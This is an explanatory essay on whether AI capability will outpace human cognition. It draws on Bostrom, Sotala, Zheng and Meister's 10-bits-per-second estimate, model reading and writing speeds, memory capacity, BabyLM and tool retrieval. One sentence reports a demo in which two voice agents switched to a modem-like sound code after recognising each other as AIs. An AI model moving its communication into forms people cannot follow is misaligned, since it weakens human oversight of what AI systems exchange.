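# Why AI capability might grow faster than human cognition: digital knowledge, tools and the limits of biology

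## What the claim says and where it comes from

A common argument about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) is that the capability of AI systems will grow faster than human cognition because AI systems are computer programs. They can take in digital text as fast as the hardware allows, use other software, and run on newer chips as manufacturers release them, and engineers can copy them exactly. The basic design of the human brain takes many generations to change, and every child has to learn to read from the beginning.

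AI capability means the tasks an AI system can do, which researchers measure by success rate, task length or task cost. Human cognition is harder to define because a person can solve problems with pencil and paper that they couldn't solve without them. Unaided cognition is what someone can perceive, remember and work out without external tools, while tool-assisted cognition is what the same person can do with writing, computers and AI systems.

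### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems have access to knowledge, software tools and hardware that human brains lack.
2. Developers can expand that access quickly.
3. Nobody can change the human brain at a similar pace.
4. Therefore AI capability will grow faster than human cognition.

The conclusion does not follow without two more assumptions, because the premises concern access and brains while the conclusion concerns capability and cognition. The first assumption is that capability rises roughly in step with access. This is far from automatic, since a library with ten times as many books does not make its readers ten times better at chemistry. The second is that "human cognition" means the brain working alone. If it includes a person using a computer, better software improves human cognition too.

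Even among people who expect rapid progress, it is an open question how much capability a given amount of access produces. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) distinguish growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) from growth in capability. When effective compute grows exponentially, capability does too if it rises in proportion to compute, but it grows only linearly if returns diminish so sharply that each equal step in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute. They think it is impossible to say definitively how capability will grow with compute.

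### How a language model works

Most of the AI systems discussed here are built around a large language model. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding desirable outputs. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights hold what the model has learned and are stored in a file as a very large set of numbers.

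When someone uses the model, software splits the text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, including the user's question, any attached documents and the model's output so far. The weights normally stay fixed during use. If a user corrects a mistake in one conversation, the correction won't carry over to the next one unless another program has stored it.

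A tool is any program the model can call, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a database. The model writes a request in an agreed format, the surrounding software runs the tool, and the result goes into the context window. An agent is a model that does this in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until the task is finished or abandoned. The software that supplies the tools, memory and instructions is called the harness, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "scaffolding".

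The "quickly" in the argument covers very different speeds. Adding new knowledge to a model's weights takes a training run, while adding a document to its context window takes seconds. A person can open the same document but can't read it as fast.

### Being ahead and pulling ahead

A level advantage is being better at a given moment. A growth advantage is improving at a higher rate. Much of the evidence for the claim is about levels, and a lead in level can go together with slower growth, as in this invented example:

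| | Score in year 0 | Score in year 10 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 110 | about 1% |
| Person with tools | 10 | 20 | about 7% |

The machine is far ahead in both years, but the person is improving faster and at these rates would overtake it before year 39. By year 10, the ratio between them has fallen from 10 to 5.5, but the difference is still 90 points.

Whether a claim about growth holds can depend on the units used. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the idea that machine intelligence might grow far beyond ours, Chalmers (2010) concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. A claim about growth is therefore only as good as the reason for caring about its units. Points on a test often lack the obvious meaning that hours of skilled work and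 dollars per task have outside the argument.

A constant lead can also look like growth because the extra work it produces accumulates. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a mind running 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year. Its total output gets further ahead each year, but its speed advantage stays at 10%. That advantage grows only if some of the work goes into making the mind even faster.

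A growth advantage needs what Chalmers calls an "extendible method", a way of producing intelligence that can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems. He expects machine learning to qualify, since people can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, although he allows that genetic engineering might change that. Extendibility is a stronger basis for the claim than any comparison of reading speeds because it concerns the process of improvement itself, but it leaves open how much each improvement yields.

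### Which humans?

The answer also depends on whether AI is compared with one unaided person, one person with tools, or a whole society with its laboratories, firms, schools and archives.

The claim is easy to meet if AI is compared with an unaided person, since the human brain hardly changes and almost any sustained improvement in AI will outpace it. It is much less certain if the person has tools, because a better model is also a better tool. Genewein and colleagues think that people would benefit from faster computers but that AI systems would benefit disproportionately. They support this with a list of digital advantages that increase with compute, rather than a measurement of assisted people. Comparing AI with a whole society is complicated because some of the growth in AI capability comes from human institutions, whose researchers build the AI systems and whose factories make the chips.

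Writers on the subject have had to define which humans AI is compared with. Genewein and colleagues call the human threshold a moving target because better technology makes people more capable. They note that, in the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence on any task by first building one. They therefore require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology available in 2010. Chalmers sets the human baseline at current standards and counts people with brain implants or technologically extended minds as artificial, so people who keep pace by merging with machines do not raise the baseline.

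Sotala writes that organisations can do more work in parallel by adding people, but that this doesn't speed up work that must be done in sequence. Peer review can counter individual bias, but groups are prone to groupthink, and small interest groups can divert a large organisation from its original goals. He also reports the researcher Bach's deflationary view that companies, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that human-level AI would add to their power without changing the kind of power they have.

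### Good, Sotala and Bostrom

The best-known early version of the claim is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a good guess. His argument depends on AI improving AI, not on access to digital text. It is an argument about growth, and it is vulnerable to diminishing returns. Chalmers describes a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if these gains continued forever, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it started.

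The survey by Sotala, then at the University of Helsinki, is closer to the present claim. It sorts the possible advantages of a "digital mind" into four categories. Digital minds include both artificial general intelligence (AI with human-like breadth) and uploads (hypothetical human minds running as software).

- Hardware advantages are faster serial processing, more parallel processing and more memory.
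- Self-improvement advantages are better algorithms, new mental modules for particular kinds of problem, and a motivational system free of boredom and fatigue.
- Co-operative advantages are copying, perfect co-operation between copies, better communication and the transfer of skills from one mind to another.
- Human handicaps are the biases that come from limited computation, from modelling every other mind as human, and from holding beliefs because they are socially useful.

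The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ten advantages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the list. Five of the advantages concern hardware: the speed of the computing elements, the speed of communication between them, their number, storage capacity, and a mixed group that includes reliability, lifespan and sensors. The other five concern software: ease of editing, ease of duplication, shared goals, shared memories, and new modules, senses and algorithms. Bostrom's list overlaps heavily with Sotala's but includes more figures. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, and light travels at 300 million metres a second. Human working memory holds about four or five items.

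These figures compare components, and they describe current levels rather than rates of growth. A chip that cycles ten million times faster than a neuron does not think ten million times faster than a person, and Bostrom himself wrote in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers. Most of the physical figures would be the same in ten years, but the amount of hardware could grow and the software could improve.

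### Sotala's two conditions

The advantages Sotala lists depend on how hardware grows and how easily minds can be modified. Superior processing power depends entirely on better hardware, and copying requires enough machines to run the copies. If software lags behind, so much hardware may accumulate that the first capable program has far more than it needs.

The kind of hardware growth also matters, because extra processors speed up only the part of a job that can run in parallel. Sotala observed that recent gains had come increasingly from adding processors in this way. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a program's work can run in parallel, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). When 90% of the work can run in parallel, a thousand processors make the program just under ten times faster. Sotala gives the usual reply, from the computer scientist John Gustafson,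 that people with more processors take on larger problems, where more of the work can run in parallel. More hardware may then make the work more thorough without finishing it sooner.

Modifiability affects nearly everything else in the survey, including new modules, freedom from bias, perfect co-operation and the transfer of skills. If general intelligence rests on a compact theory, a mind that grasped the theory could improve itself efficiently, but improvement could be difficult and slow if intelligence is a collection of special tricks. Sotala left open how far these advantages could be realised.

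### What today's systems have

Current language models already have some of these advantages. Genewein and colleagues note that they can take in several books in seconds and can already memorise large parts of the internet. Their developers can copy them without loss, pause them and run them on any sufficiently powerful computer. Chips do not tire, as Bostrom wrote, but this advantage has been limited in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence up to December 2025, found that simple errors could still derail AI systems during multi-step projects.

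Other advantages exist in a weaker form than Bostrom and Sotala imagined. Bostrom pictured a billion copies pooling what they learned each hour. In practice, developers collect feedback from use and fine-tune the model in rounds. Sotala described digital minds that would give each other self-contained skill modules. The nearest common technique is distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

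The minds in Sotala's paper could modify themselves with the help of their own design documents, which they could read. Developers today know a model's complete code but understand little of how it works inside, because the code doesn't show much about what billions of trained weights do. They change a model by training it further and testing the result. This fits one route Sotala described, trying many variants and keeping the good ones, but not the idea of a mind that inspects itself and corrects what it finds. AI systems now contribute to AI research, but Genewein and colleagues describe its automation as having only just begun.

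The evidence is mixed on whether AI is free of human cognitive biases, as Sotala supposed it might be. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, reviews the experiments. One, by Imannezhad and colleagues, tested a basic rule of probability, that two things together cannot be likelier than either alone. People broke the rule in 58.5% of judgments and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 18.8%. Results conflict on anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. One group found less of it in larger models and in models trained to reason step by step, while another found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were told to ignore the number. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) cites further work in which models reproduced several established human biases, though perhaps at different strengths, and cautions that similar behaviour need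 not come from similar processes. Language models learn largely from human writing and seem to have picked up some of its errors.

Perfect co-operation is still hypothetical. Sotala's version requires minds that have no self-interest and share a single goal system. Two copies of a model with identical weights may still pursue different ends if their instructions and context windows differ.

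## How fast people and AI systems take in and act on information

Language models read far faster than people, but a fairer comparison also includes acting on what was read. Throughput is the amount of information, in bits per second, that passes from input to chosen action. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and ten bits are enough to choose among 1,024.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024), neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that people have a throughput of about 10 bits per second. They collected measurements that span most of a century. Their first example is the game Twenty Questions. Twenty well-chosen yes/no questions can distinguish about a million things, and a player needs a few seconds to think of a thing, so the player chooses at 10 bits per second or less.

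### The typist and the speedcuber

Their main example is a typist who copies a handwritten manuscript. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two words a second. If a word has five characters and each character carries about one bit, the rate is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

English text carries only one bit per character because a reader can often guess the next letter, and a letter that anyone could guess carries little information. Picking one of 32 equally likely keys would take five bits. Typists rely on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they have to type random characters. The typing figure also describes a fast typist. The New York Times (2024) reports that researchers in Finland analysed 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers and found an average of 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second.

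The general formula is *I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*). *H*(*A*), the entropy of a person's actions, measures how hard the actions are to predict and equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible action. *H*(*A*|*C*) is the unpredictability that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. If a typist makes no mistakes, the manuscript determines every keystroke and *H*(*A*|*C*) is zero. Zheng and Meister ignore variations that don't change the text, such as hitting a key harder or yawning between words.

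Blindfolded speedcubing suggests that finger speed is not the main limit on how fast people take in and act on information. The player inspects a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it, which separates looking from moving. In 2023 the American speedcuber Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of inspection. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits during inspection, or 11.8 bits per second. If hands were the main limit, inspection should have taken a much smaller share of the time.

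Memory contests give similar rates. The order of a shuffled deck of cards holds about 226 bits, and the 2018 record holder memorised a deck in 12.74 seconds, or roughly 18 bits per second. Contestants cannot start recalling the order until five minutes after they first see the deck, so the rate does not seem to depend on remembering the cards for only a few seconds.

The estimates in the paper run from about 5 to about 50 bits per second:

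| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
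| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

"About 10" is therefore a rough centre for figures that differ by a factor of ten. Zheng and Meister think many of the individual estimates are accurate to within a factor of two. Their Tetris figure looks low even from their own inputs. A T-shaped piece has 36 possible placements, or 5.2 bits, and top players place three or four pieces a second, so the upper limit should be 16 to 21 bits per second.

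The estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites one study that puts speech at about 39 bits per second, counting sounds, and another that puts it at about 13, counting words. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* reports an experiment that put cognitive control, the ability to steer one's own attention and decisions, at 3 to 4 bits per second. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle describes the bottleneck as consistently below 50 bits per second. He accepts this limit even though his company, Paradromics, develops brain implants and would gain if people could use more bandwidth.

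### A billion bits in, ten bits out

The senses take in information much faster than people act on it. Zheng and Meister calculate that one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second. An eye has about six million cones, which together can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. That is about 100 million times the 10 bits per second of behaviour, a ratio Zheng and Meister call the "sifting number".

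The ratio depends on where one measures the input. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain, has a capacity of 100 million bits per second or less. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports a lower figure of roughly 10 million, which other researchers reached by scaling up recordings from guinea pigs. That figure makes the ratio a million to one. The comparison also counts information in two ways, since the sensory figure includes every detail the cells could signal and the behavioural figure includes only what matters to the task. The gap would still be large after allowing for these differences.

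Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap between how fast people take in information and how fast they act on it to the difference between parallel and serial processing. The retina sends a million signals at once, and the visual cortex processes thousands of small patches of the scene in parallel. Deliberate thought seems to handle one thing at a time. When two tasks compete, people delay the second until they have dealt with the first. Listeners at a party follow one conversation and lose the others, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

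Nobody has a good explanation for why people act on information so much more slowly than their senses take it in. Simulated circuits of about 2,000 neurons can make simple perceptual decisions, so the brain appears to have more than enough neurons to make many of them in parallel. Meister told Scientific American, in *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second. The operator of an AI system can do something similar by running many copies of a model.

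### What the estimate leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He told The New York Times that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". In 2025 he and J. Andrew Pruszynski published the objection as a comment in *Nature Neuroscience*. In Xie and Alanwar's summary, the limit seems to hold for deliberate cognition, but movement control engages most neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's information throughput.

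Zheng and Meister had already replied to a different point about unconscious processing, that the brain might absorb large amounts of visual detail without the person noticing. They cite an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens saw line orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself. Even if they learned the new distribution perfectly, they gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a reasonable reply about learning from images, but it doesn't answer Sauerbrei's point about movement.

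Sauerbrei's objection matters a great deal for robots but much less for language models. He called the argument he objected to "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, and people usually think of conscious tasks such as reading, writing and deliberate choice when they compare themselves with a chatbot.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why even conscious tasks involve more than the bit count captures. A skilled player who turns one face of a Rubik's cube makes a single choice, but carrying it out involves finger positions, grip, touch and small corrections. Similarly, a short sentence can convey a lot to a listener who shares the speaker's knowledge and situation. Jiang also notes that all existing measurements come from people who act through their bodies, and considers it an open empirical question whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans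 or meanings.

A more basic limitation is that throughput measures how quickly someone selects among known options, not how well they choose. A typist who copies out a proof in an hour has a far higher throughput than the mathematician who spent a year finding it. A computer copying a file has a throughput millions of times higher than either, but it doesn't need to understand what it copies. Zheng and Meister don't claim that throughput measures the quality of thought, and say that they do not regard information theory as a "magic bullet". Their estimate is good evidence that people take in and act on information slowly, but it can't show that a faster system thinks better.

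### How a language model reads and writes

A language model reads faster than it writes. All the tokens in a document it is given are available from the start, so the chips can process thousands of them at once within each layer of the network, although the layers have to run in order. Writing is slower because the model has to finish one token before it can start on the next.

Memory further widens the gap between how fast a model reads and how fast it writes. To produce each token, the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 3,000 gigabytes a second, fetching them takes a thirtieth of a second, so the model can write at most about 30 tokens a second for one user. When the model reads, the chips can fetch the weights once and apply them to thousands of tokens. Engineers can speed up writing by spreading the weights over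 several chips, or by having a small model draft several tokens that the large model then checks together.

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the limit on how fast they write also slows their reasoning. Like people, they take in a lot of information in parallel, then process it through a narrow serial stage. That stage may not need to be in words. Xie and Alanwar cite models that reason in their internal numerical states, or in images, and do better on several tasks than models that reason in text. They also describe a hackathon demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents switched from English to a modem-like sound code once each had confirmed that the other was an AI.

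Zheng and Meister's calculation for the typist also works for a language model. Assuming three quarters of a word per token, five characters per word and one bit per character, each token carries about 3.75 bits. A model that writes three tokens a second already outpaces the 120-word-per-minute typist. At an illustrative 100 tokens a second, it produces 375 bits per second, about 37 times the typist's rate. The model is already far ahead on this measure, and faster chips can widen the gap. The calculation does not account for the quality or accuracy of the text.

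Zheng and Meister write that machines will clearly excel at any task people now do, simply because computing power doubles every two years. Their paper's measurements don't support that conclusion, because none of them is about how much capability extra computing power produces.

### Why neuron and chip speeds are a poor guide

Bostrom's figures for neurons and chips are a poor guide to the speed of thought, as the brain itself shows. Neurons in the cortex typically fire only a few times a second, and each spike carries about 2 bits, so a single neuron transmits about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate the same rate for an entire person, who has roughly 100 billion neurons. Vision and deliberate thought also use very similar neurons, although vision handles vastly more information.

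Clock speed is just as misleading for a language model. Producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, so a model that uses 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations. A two-gigahertz processor that did one operation per cycle would take 100 seconds to write a single token, more than 250 times as long as the typist. AI chips are fast because they do thousands of operations at once. A model's speed depends on how many operations each token needs, how many of them can run in parallel and how quickly the weights arrive from memory.

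### Reading a 10-million-word archive

A person can take far longer than an AI system to read a large archive. Xie and Alanwar put the non-fiction reading speed of a 20-year-old native speaker of American English at 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading an archive of ten million words would take 700 hours, or more than 17 working weeks of 40 hours. Skimming at 700 words a minute would cut this to 238 hours, but Zheng and Meister note that comprehension suffers at that speed.

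For a model, ten million words are about 13.3 million tokens. Reading speeds and prices vary with the model, the hardware and the provider, so these figures are only illustrative:

| | Assumption | Result for the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Person's time | 238 words a minute | 700 hours |
| Model's time | 10,000 tokens a second | 22 minutes |
| Model's price | $3 per million tokens read | $40 |

On these assumptions, the model is about 1,900 times faster. Doubling its speed would cut the time from 22 minutes to 11, and doubling the price per token would raise the cost from $40 to $80, but neither change would affect the comparison much.

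The calculation assumes that the model reads everything once and writes nothing. If its context window holds a million tokens, it has to read the archive in at least 14 parts, and the first part is no longer in the window when it reaches the last. It can keep notes, but at 2,000 tokens per part and a writing speed of 100 tokens a second, they add almost five minutes. The notes amount to about 0.2% of the tokens the model reads but lengthen the job by a fifth. If they omit a detail needed for a later question, the model also has to go back to the documents.

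The 22-minute figure also doesn't measure how much the model understood. A model can overlook a fact deep in a long input or confuse two similar passages. A person who has spent 700 hours with an archive will have forgotten most of the wording, but has probably learned which writers are unreliable and which files are missing. The model starts its next job with no memory of the archive unless it has kept good notes.

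### From fast reading to finished work

If a person has to check the model's work, the checking can easily take longer than the model's reading. Someone who reads just 5% of the archive to look for mistakes needs 35 hours, about 95 times as long as the model took to read all of it. Making the model read twice as fast would save another 11 minutes. A historian whose project takes 2,000 hours, including 700 hours of reading, would finish about 1.5 times faster if the reading took no time, and checking would reduce that gain. After the first big increase in reading speed, further increases add very little unless the rest of the work speeds up too.

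Speed matters more in real-time competition than in settings designed for people. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players command armies in real time, professionals reach 1,000 actions a minute in intense battles. Zheng and Meister report that tournaments let machines play against people only at a rate of actions that people can sustain, which suggests that raw speed would otherwise be a major advantage. Speed would help less in driving a car on public roads, because engineers designed roads and intersections for human drivers and a faster mind would often have to wait for traffic.

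In research, the benefit of taking in more information seems to depend on the task. Xie and Alanwar point out that a scientific paper leaves out failed experiments and much of the detail, which suits a slow human reader. They describe an alternative for AI agents, a package that keeps the raw evidence and a record of what the researchers tried. With these packages, agents' accuracy on questions about the research rose from 72.4% to 93.7%, but their success rate on PaperBench, which tests whether they can reproduce published results, rose only from 57.4% to 64.4%.

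## Stored knowledge and looked-up knowledge

A model's knowledge can sit in its weights, in its context window, or in an outside store such as a website, a database or a company's files. Each place takes in knowledge at a different speed and keeps it for a different time:

| Place | How knowledge gets in | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers train the model for weeks or months | Until they train it again |
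| Context window | A user or a program inserts text in seconds | Until the job ends |
| Outside store | People and programs add documents | Until someone changes or deletes them |

*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a test of how models learn to use tools by trying them out, lists frozen knowledge among the basic limitations of language models. If a model's training data end in June, its weights hold nothing about what happened in July. An outside source can hold that information, but the model can use it only after software copies the relevant text into the context window, a step engineers call retrieval.

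### How retrieval works

Suppose a user asks who won an election last week. Retrieval usually takes five steps:

1. Query: the model writes a search request.
2. Ranking: the search program compares the request with an index of documents and puts the best matches first. Some programs look for shared words and give rare words more weight. Others use a neural network to turn the request and every passage into lists of numbers, then pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's.
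3. Insertion: the harness copies the top passages into the context window, usually with their titles and addresses.
4. Answer: the model continues writing, and the probability of each next token now depends on the passages as well as the weights.
5. Citation: the model attaches a source to each claim. The citation is generated text like the rest of the answer, so it can point to a passage that doesn't support the claim.

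If the first passages don't help, the model can search again with a different query. It can also skip the search and answer from its weights, which is risky when the question is about recent events.

Retrieval is particularly useful for obscure facts. *KARLA* (2026), which presents a way for models to answer questions from a user's own database, cites evidence that models store facts about rarely mentioned people and things less reliably than facts about commonly mentioned ones. It also describes how Zhao and colleagues trained models from the start to look facts up. They left the looked-up values out of the training objective, so training did not reward the models for memorising them.

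### How much a brain and a model can hold

Zheng and Meister give two upper bounds on how much information the human brain holds, which differ by a factor of more than 10,000. The first assumes that each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, stores 5 bits, for a total of roughly 50 terabytes (5 × 10¹⁴ bits). The second assumes that a person takes in 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, which comes to just under 4 gigabytes (about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits). The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes to that.

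Both bounds are generous, since most combinations of synapse strengths would not make a working brain and nobody learns at full speed without sleeping. The lower bound also depends heavily on the assumed rate of intake. Zheng and Meister describe this rate as that of a champion card memoriser, but they put the champion's rate at 17.7 bits per second, which would give a bound of about 7 gigabytes.

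Researchers measure a model's capacity in bits per parameter. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of them weights. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on controlled sets of three-part facts, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). The models could store up to 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter took up only 8 bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random data, which contain no patterns, so a model can reproduce them only by storing them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

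The result depends on the set-up. In a similar experiment reported in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), models that had to memorise random labels stored only about 0.78 bits per parameter.

For a model with a trillion parameters, the calculation at 2 bits each is

10¹² parameters × 2 bits = 2 × 10¹² bits = 250 gigabytes.

This is a large extrapolation, because the models that Morris and colleagues trained had at most 1.5 billion parameters. The same calculation with the other rates gives the following comparison:

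| What the figure counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Possible settings of a brain's synapses | about 50 terabytes |
| A person's intake over 100 years | under 4 gigabytes |
| File of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter | 1 terabyte |
| Its stored knowledge at 3.6 bits per parameter | 450 gigabytes |
| Its stored knowledge at 2 bits per parameter | 250 gigabytes |
| Its stored knowledge at 0.78 bits per parameter | 98 gigabytes |

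These figures measure different things. The synapse count measures what the brain's hardware could represent, so its nearest counterpart is the size of the model's file. The 4 gigabytes measure what a person could take in, excluding whatever the brain learns about controlling movement, and people forget most of it. The bits-per-parameter figures measure what models retained when researchers trained them to store as much as they could.

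Even so, a trillion-parameter model can probably hold far more explicit facts than any person, since even the lowest estimate is about 25 times the bound on a lifetime's intake. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters are enough to hold more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises a much lower estimate of capacity by Lu and colleagues, who calculate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database.

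A stored fact is also useless if the model can't produce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that recall is the bottleneck for facts in the weights. If so, developers could get more facts out of a model without making it larger.

### How much text a child needs

Children learn language from far fewer words than models do. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, tests how well models learn from about as many words as a child encounters. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main tracks, which limit the training text to 10 million and 100 million words, amounts the organisers chose as realistic for a developing child.

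Commercial models train on far more text. Alibaba reported training its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, one of the largest training sets any developer has disclosed. That is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the higher BabyLM limit. At one bit per character, the text contains about 17 terabytes of information. A trillion-parameter model could store at most about 3% of this, so it has to learn general patterns and discard most of the detail.

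BabyLM entrants have improved results by changing how models learn. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), a model by Edman and Fraser won on language tasks in the 10-million-word track in 2025. It learned by filling in hidden words, and their method changed which words it hid as training went on. Other strong entries combined filling in hidden words with predicting the next word. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues announced the 2026 competition in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), and it adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

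The rules still allow more training than the word limits suggest. Entrants may go through the text ten times, so a model in the larger track can process a billion words, and the main tracks set no limit on computing power. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the first competition's corpora was the kind of language a child might encounter. It also cites a study in English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently help models learn grammar.

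Children see what people are talking about and get replies when they speak, which text doesn't provide. They also learn much less than a commercial model, which takes in law, chemistry and dozens of languages along with grammar. A ratio of 270,000 therefore overstates how much worse the model's learning method is. The method is still worse, though, especially for work where few examples exist. A new nurse can learn a hospital's unusual procedure from a few demonstrations, but training that procedure reliably into a model's weights may take many more examples. Putting the instructions in the context window is quicker, but they are gone when the job ends.

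Children can learn a language from tens of millions of words, so developers may have a lot of room to make their training methods more efficient.

### Memorising facts or looking them up

A model has to be larger to store more facts in its weights, but not necessarily to look more facts up. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. In its set-up, a fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "United Kingdom". A type of model passes the paper's test if, for every dataset in a given family, some setting of its weights lets it answer every question correctly.

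If the model has to answer from its weights alone, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to the number of facts. A counting argument shows why. Suppose each of *F* facts can have any of *V* values. There are then *V*^*F* possible datasets, and each needs its own setting of the weights. A model with *P* parameters that store *b* bits each has at most 2^(*bP*) settings, so

*bP* ≥ *F* log₂ *V*.

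Storing which of 1,024 possible birthplaces each of a million people has takes 10 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model needs at least 5 million parameters for birthplaces alone.

A model that can query a database does not need to be larger when the database covers more people. It only has to copy the name and the attribute from the question into a query, then copy the value from the result into its answer, and neither step gets harder as the database grows.

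The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The facts are independent. If most people in a town were born there, a model can store the rule and the exceptions, which takes less room.
- The tool returns the right value. The theorem does not cover a database with missing or false entries.
- The guarantee is that a suitable setting of the weights exists. Whether training will find it is a separate question, which the researchers tested by experiment.
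- The fixed size holds as the number of names grows. It does not follow that a model can handle any new kind of attribute at no cost.

Odonnat (2026) describes the experiments in slides of the same title. The team trained small models on up to about 100,000 facts and looked for the smallest model that recalled at least 95% of them. This size grew in line with the number of facts when models had to memorise them, but stopped growing after a certain point when models could query a database. The models with a database also began by memorising, and learned a general rule for writing queries only with larger datasets. They could then answer questions from databases they had not seen in training.

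In a second set of experiments, the team taught up to 50,000 new facts to six existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Models that memorised the facts did worse on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses a sensible ending for a short passage. Models that learned to use the database kept their earlier performance and needed far fewer training steps. This is a practical reason to leave facts outside the weights even when they would fit.

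*T1* (2025) similarly proves that a model no longer needs to memorise a table of sums if it can call a checking program.

The theorem removes a limit on the model, but the database still has to contain the answer. The theorem also gives machines no special advantage, since a clerk with a card index doesn't need a bigger brain when the index doubles in size. Connecting a model to a search engine is therefore mostly a one-time gain. Further gains depend on how fast the database grows and how well the model uses it.

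### What access does not give

A model with good search tools can still invent facts, especially when it answers without searching. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) examines a common case, made-up scholarly references, in 38 models. For small models and rare topics, the output was formatted like a reference but its content was invented. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of parameters and with how often a topic appeared in the training data, then levelled off near the top. Larger models gained mainly on less-cited work, so they will still make things up, but about more obscure subjects. A curve based on model size and topic frequency explained about 60% of the variation among the 16 models used to fit it.

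Adding more text to the context window does not always help, because models can overlook facts in long inputs. A search that returns five good passages can be more useful than one that returns five hundred.

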